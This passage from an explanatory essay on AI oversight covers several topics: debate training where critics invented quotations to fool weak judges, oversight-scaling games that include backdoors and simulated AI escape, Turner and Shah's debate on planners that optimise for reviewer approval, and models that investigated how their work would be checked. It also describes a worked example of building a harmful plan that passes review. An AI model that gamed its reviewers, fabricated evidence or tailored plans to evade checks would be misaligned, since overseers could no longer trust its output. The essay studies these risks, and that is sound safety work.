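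The critic wasn't honest either. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned from its reward to object to nearly everything. Many objections were valid complaints about skipped steps, and others were quibbles over wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the planner's solution, and the judge often believed them. When the planner could reply, training with the weak judge produced a planner nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

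It is unclear why accuracy held up when the arguments were so poor, and Kenton and colleagues don't claim to know. They did find that spotting errors isn't the critic's main obstacle. When they trained the critic with the answer key, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. So a critic could know about the lead and still fail to persuade the board.

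Kenton and colleagues describe three other studies from 2026 with less encouraging results. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics, accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic without debate training helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right from wrong. Gould and colleagues found that adding a round of criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Kenton and colleagues themselves got no benefit from critics that didn't train alongside the planner.

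They also tried two methods without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, and making the planner number its steps led to lower accuracy. Giving the reviewer more material is therefore not enough. Even when misconduct is detected, penalising it can sometimes teach a model to hide it.

Debate may work less well outside mathematics. The judge in this study could often work out the answer itself, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no definite answer. Whether a plan with slow social effects is good is usually such a question.

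### When the reviewer is much weaker

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on the state of the field, argues that people can still understand what the models of its time do by reviewing their work directly, and that AI help is useful only because the transcripts are long. If so, reviewers mostly lack time, and the optimist's remedy of longer, better-aided review would help. It might not be enough for a planner far more capable than its reviewers, because they might not be able to understand its work.

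Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as that gap widens. They set language models against each other in four games, each with a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. They gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. A guard rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

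$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a measure of each model's general ability, its rating on the Chatbot Arena website.

| Game | What the guard does | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among the players | Helps both sides, guards more |
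| Debate | A judge picks the right side of a debate | Helps the judge, but not the debaters |
| Backdoor code | An auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program | Helps opponents more |
| Wargame | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps the guard, hardly the opponent |

In three of the four games, ability improved guarding more than evasion, at least over the range of models tested. The debate result depended on the questions, and on one of the four question sets ability made little difference to either side. The backdoor game looks bad for reviewers because more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors fooled the auditor no more often than those of weaker models.

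When the gap in ability is wide, a trusted model could oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. This works only if every step succeeds. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points ahead of the trusted one, skill at the oversight game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and an overseer is 400 points better at the game than an equally able opponent. A single step then succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together. Four steps succeed together only 52 percent of the time, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the smaller gaps. Without the overseer's 400-point advantage, even two steps are worse than one, succeeding about 6 percent of the time instead of 9.

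Engels and colleagues apply this theory to their games, assuming a 400-point gap in general ability. They estimate that chained oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent with backdoor code and 9.4 percent in the wargame. The rates are lower against stronger opponents. A guard that starts far enough behind can therefore lose most of the time, even if it gains more from ability than its opponent does.

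These success rates were measured against models trying to get past the guard, so they don't show how often an ordinary planner would hide a harm. The games are also simplified. Many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and acting out an escape is much easier than escaping. The debate figure, the best of the four, assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but capable models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

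## Planners that aim at approval and planners that aim at results

The opponents in those games had instructions to get past a guard. An ordinary planner does not, but it may end up doing much the same thing, depending on how it produces its plans. A low base rate of hidden harms limits the danger if the planner drafts plans for other reasons and the reviewer only filters them, but it gives little protection if the planner builds its plans to score well with the reviewer.

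### Drawing a bad plan and building one

Suppose the water board now asks for lead readings from kitchen taps. A plan can stop adding the corrosion-control chemical and still get past the board with real readings that look excellent. It has the utility's staff take their samples in the newer streets, in winter (cold water dissolves less lead), and after running the tap for several minutes.

Suppose also that each choice has 32 options, and that a planner with ordinary engineering habits takes the option in question about one time in 32, independently for each choice. All four then occur together in about one draft in a million. If the board carries out the best of $N$ drafts,

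$$\text{chance that it carries out this plan} \;\le\; N \times \text{base rate},$$

because a plan can't win unless the planner has drafted it. The limit is about 1 in 10,000 for 100 drafts and about 1 percent for 10,000 drafts, however highly the plan would score.

The same planner could instead improve a single draft, trying all 32 options for one choice, keeping the one that scores best, and moving on to the next choice. It starts with the sampling, where testing in the newer streets gives slightly cleaner readings and raises the score a little. Sampling in winter and running the tap first raise it again. By the time the planner gets to the chemical, stopping it saves money and barely changes the readings. The planner needs no information about lead to build the one-in-a-million plan this way, and the board has to score only 128 versions.

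A planner that understands the board needs even fewer attempts. It could work out from the board's form and past decisions that approval depends on the readings and not the sampling method, then write the plan straight away.

| How the planner works | Versions the board scores | Chance that the board carries out the bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts independently | 100 | at most 0.01% |
| Drafts independently | 10,000 | at most 1% |
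| Revises one draft, keeping whatever scores better | 128 | certain, in this example |
| Works out what the board rewards | 1 | depends on how well it understands the board |

The revising planner succeeded because each of the four choices raised the score by itself. If they had raised it only in combination, revising would hardly have done better than drawing plans at random, and the planner would probably have had to understand the board to find the plan.

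In an online exchange about planning, one commenter makes a similar point about images. Choosing the five images that a face-recognition program scores highest won't necessarily favour the strange images that fool the program. Generating images in proportion to their scores carries a much greater risk of favouring them. RL is closer to revising than to independent drafting, because each round of training starts from a planner that has already learned from the previous round's scores.

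### Turner's two children

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people should not build any planners that aim at scores. He was criticising designs in which one part of an AI system proposes plans, another grades them, and the first aims only at high grades. He calls this *grader-optimization*. He and Garrett Baker illustrated the problem with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school.

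In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, so each day he picks the plan he predicts she would rate highest. At first the two boys behave alike. Then the boy who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher. The boy starts to work a little less and spend more time near the teacher.

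Turner imagines both boys becoming far more intelligent than their mother. The boy who cares about ratings studies how she forms them and discovers that meaningless scribbles on a blackboard, together with a tilt of the head, would get a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

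Neither boy tampers with his mother. The rating could even be hypothetical, such as the one Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner's argument doesn't cover every use of ratings in training. A boy whose mother praises him for hard work might come to care about the work, just as a planner rewarded for approved plans might come to aim at something other than approval.

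Choosing the highest-rated of many options tends to select overrated ones, a problem economists and statisticians call the *optimizer's curse*. Turner thinks it is usually mild. A researcher comparing three projects might drop the best one because he was grumpy when he considered it, but that mistake wouldn't be fatal. The curse is worst when the planner looks for the reviewer's errors. Turner also considers such a design wasteful, because the planner spends effort finding errors that the reviewer is trying to avoid.

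Even when the goal is as simple as planting flowers, Turner expects a sufficiently capable planner to find ways to fool the reviewer judging its plans, if it can choose from a wide range of real-world actions. He is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar ability, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. These figures are his personal judgment.

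He allows exceptions. A planner with only a few actions to choose from has little chance of fooling anyone. A grader that accepts one exact plan and rejects everything else is also safe, but somebody has to know the plan already. The water board could safely approve "replace these six pumps", but the danger returns when it asks for savings that its own engineers couldn't have found.

### Whether trained values would be any safer

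Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that this is an important argument about systems that search for highly rated plans. But he objected that Turner was comparing a flawed reviewer with correctly trained values. The mother also has to instil the right values in her son. She might raise a boy who values challenges that require hard work, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

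Shah thinks any capable system's plans result from strong selection for something, and that they will be bad if that something is slightly wrong. He applies this to Turner's usual example, an AI that people want to make diamonds. If it produces pictures of diamonds during training and people reward it because they think the diamonds are real, they may teach it to value the pictures. It could later make pictures on a vast scale without ever trying to fool a reviewer, because the reviewer's mistake has become part of what it values.

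Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who posts as So8res, has similar doubts about Turner's own proposal for training such an AI. He expects the result to be a jumble of motives that merely correlated with diamonds during training. An AI that pursued these motives to the limit would probably fill the universe with something other than diamonds. He also doubts that any real concern for diamonds would survive the training.

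Turner replied in a follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, that values don't have to be perfect. He describes a value as an influence on someone's decisions in a range of situations. Someone who likes candy can get a lot of it even if the liking isn't always active. An otherwise considerate man who becomes abusive in one holiday home can stay away from it if he knows about the problem and doesn't start out there. According to Turner, values like these direct a planner's search, whereas in grader-optimization the search works against the grader, so a single badly overrated plan can ruin everything.

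Turner also argued that grader-optimization faces a second difficulty in addition to the one Shah described. Developers have to make the planner care about the grades and make the grader care about diamonds, and even if they succeed at both, the planner doesn't care about diamonds. Another commenter, Charles Foster, distinguishes how a system makes decisions from how training made it that way. Turner's argument is about how the system makes decisions, while Shah's objection is about training, and Foster thinks that objection applies to both designs.

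Shah answered that he worries about a planner having the wrong values, not about a value that occasionally fails to operate. A planner that values pictures of diamonds, for example, will use all its ability to produce pictures. He also doubts that grader-optimization adds much difficulty, because instilling the right values already requires people to recognise good results during training. If they can tell real diamonds from pictures when they hand out rewards, they can already do much of what judging plans requires.

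Shah adds that a reviewer could see more than the finished plan. Suppose a plan is to make a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond. The reviewer may not know what the sequence does, but could find out from the reasoning the planner used to choose it. A well-designed reviewer would therefore see that reasoning, or even the model's whole training history.

The water example suggests that each of them is partly right. Suppose the utility trains a planner on the original form, which had no line for tap water, and the planner comes to value low costs, a steady supply and clean water at the plant. It will propose stopping the chemical without trying to mislead anyone, as Shah fears. But if the board later adds a question about the taps, its next proposal will probably reveal the lead, because it has no reason to arrange the sampling to hide the lead. A planner that aims at the board's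 score would instead propose new pumps or choose where and when to sample, whichever scored higher. New checks therefore work better against planners with mistaken values than against planners that want approval.

### Whether planners can avoid the search

Turner points out that people usually choose without a vast search. He says that in most planning sessions he considers no more than three plans, and that most of the work is coming up with them. Someone who thinks of a few ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader-optimizer, because he wants the fun and not a high estimate of it.

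Shah doesn't think that considering two or three plans is safer in itself, because it matters how the planner produced them. The table above supports him, since a single plan from a planner that understands the board can be more dangerous than 10,000 independent drafts. He considers several ways in which a short list might be safer:

- The plans could resemble ones that people or AI systems have already tried. Shah thinks this would help for a while, but that people will eventually want new kinds of plan.
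- The planner could choose from a set of safe plans, but someone would have to say which plans are safe and why the planner would stay within the set.
- The planner's values could produce good plans, which again depends on training the right values.
- Nothing could be selecting the plans strongly, but such a planner probably wouldn't be very capable.

Another commenter thinks Turner is in effect telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. That might be acceptable if planning isn't useful, or if people could persuade everyone to avoid it. Otherwise, developers will need a safe way to get the benefits of planning. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, adds that an AI system that searches as hard as possible could defeat one that doesn't, for example in economic competition.

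Turner replied that he has no objection to planning. He thinks an exhaustive search is inefficient because it spends effort on plans that exploit the planner's own errors, and then on resisting those plans. A planner that aims at results has a reason to avoid such plans from the start.

Wei Dai was not convinced, because people already try to avoid fooling themselves and still invent cults and crazy ideologies. He argued that an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would come across such ideas just as often. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but said that most of these cases involve people trying to influence others. He also accepted another commenter's example, in which the boy who values hard work reads about brain surgery and asks a friend to operate on him to improve his concentration.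 Turner agreed that the boy can make a terrible mistake this way, but said that he isn't looking for one.

Wei Dai also pointed to charitable funders, who choose among proposals written to win their money. Nobody considers this hopeless, and funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that they should, because the world already contains people who want status and power. But someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add applicants who cared only about the funder's verdict. Developers are partly in that designer's position because they choose how to train their planners, but they don't fully control what goals the planners learn.

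Turner and Shah turned out to agree on more than it first seemed. Shah thinks most AI systems in the near and medium term will probably aim directly at results, even if developers train them with debate or other forms of assisted review. Turner agrees that such training produces systems that aim directly at results, and he thinks developers, fortunately, won't get grader-optimizers. If they are right, using approval in training need not produce a planner that aims at approval.

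Turner and Shah still disagree about which design would be easier to make safe. Turner considers it much harder to get good results from a planner that seeks high grades. Shah thinks an imperfect reviewer could still be good enough that the planner can't exploit its errors. He also sees an advantage in a planner that follows its reviewer's judgment, because people don't yet know everything they want. If the reviewer can't decide between diamonds and sapphires, it can give the highest grade to a plan that helps people make up their minds, whereas a planner with fixed values needs an answer in advance. If he had to choose, Shah would currently choose the planner that aims at grades.

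### Bad plans from a planner that deceives no one

One writer on alignment argues that human approval would not be a sufficient check even if planners never tried to deceive anyone, because true statements in the right order can persuade people to do bad things. A planner can manipulate people this way without thinking about it if the process that produced the planner favours whatever people find convincing.

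Suppose the water board receives a truthful summary of the corrosion plan that mentions the lead. The board would reject most versions, but would accept one in ten, perhaps because the lead comes after several pages about poor families' water bills. If the planner writes 20 versions and the board's reaction to each is independent, the chance that it would accept at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

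Choosing the highest-scoring version will usually produce a summary that gets the plan approved. No version contains a lie, and the planner need not know which facts the board is likely to overlook. If the board misses the lead, the summary has concealed it without anyone intending that. If the board reads about the lead and the presentation persuades it to accept the harm, the plan doesn't count as a hidden-harm plan, but the town still gets lead in its water, and more disclosure wouldn't prevent that.

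The writer compares such mistakes to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would need to eat. People may fail to ask about an effect that they would immediately care about if they thought of it. They may judge a plan by measures that are easy to defend in public, or become so attached to it that they explain away its faults.

The writer argues that a plan can be bad even when well-informed people approve of it, because approval at one moment is only part of the evidence about what people value. Their everyday choices, what they enjoy, their communities' views and their own later judgments also count. Selecting for immediate approval can find plans on which this evidence conflicts. The writer accepts that a fault nobody could ever recognise might not be a fault at all, so the argument depends on people making mistakes that they would later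 regret.

Plans that set up a procedure for future decisions are especially hard to judge. The board might approve a plan to revise the town's water standards each year according to customers' complaints, which sounds democratic and responsive. But people can't taste lead, so they won't complain about it, and the standard for lead could become weaker every year without the board ever approving that result.

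One commenter suggests first asking an honest AI system for help, including asking it whether there are questions people would regret asking it. Another replies that no system can avoid misleading people altogether, because even a true statement can leave the listener with false impressions. The system has to judge which false impressions matter, which requires understanding what people value.

The writer admits that nobody in AI safety plans to solve deception and then simply optimize for approval. The writer also doesn't establish how often honest persuasion leads to bad plans. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew is a mild real-world example, since a flattering reply can win a good rating and encourage an impulsive decision without containing a false statement.

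### What planners trained on approval seem to aim at

A planner that has learned to repeat whatever earned a high score can behave just like one that aims for a high score. The difference should appear when a planner gets a new reviewer and learns of a weakness it has never exploited. A planner that aims for approval has an immediate reason to exploit the weakness, while one that follows learned habits will carry on as before.

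The behavior of Lyu and colleagues' planner looks more like habit. It first exploited the flaw that had brought it the most rewards, even when the judge missed another flaw more often. A planner that understood the judge would have had reason to start with the flaw the judge missed most often. But such a small model may be too weak to work out what its judge will accept.

Other planners adapted more closely to their reviewers. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice only to users who seemed gullible, so it was using information about the person who would rate it. But training had repeatedly rewarded it for treating such users differently, so it may have learned a rule about certain descriptions without any wider aim of getting good ratings. The fake comments from judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment make sense only as an attempt to influence the judge,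 but training could have produced them by rewarding a few accidental examples.

The behaviour of more capable models looks more like construction. While working, GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests and some of the models AISI tested investigated how their work would be checked. They may have been aiming for a high score, or they may have treated passing the tests as the assigned task. Either way, a low rate of cheating on tasks where cheating brings no benefit would be little evidence of what they do when cheating is the easier way to pass.

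These studies recorded what the models did, which leaves their aims uncertain. But a developer can still test whether a planner uses what it knows about its reviewer, by giving the same planner different information about that reviewer. For example, the utility could ask for one plan after saying that the health department will test taps in the oldest streets, and another after saying that nobody will test them. If the planner keeps the corrosion chemical only when it expects the tests, it is fitting its plan to the reviewer, and the low base rate of harm in its ordinary drafts is no longer very reassuring.
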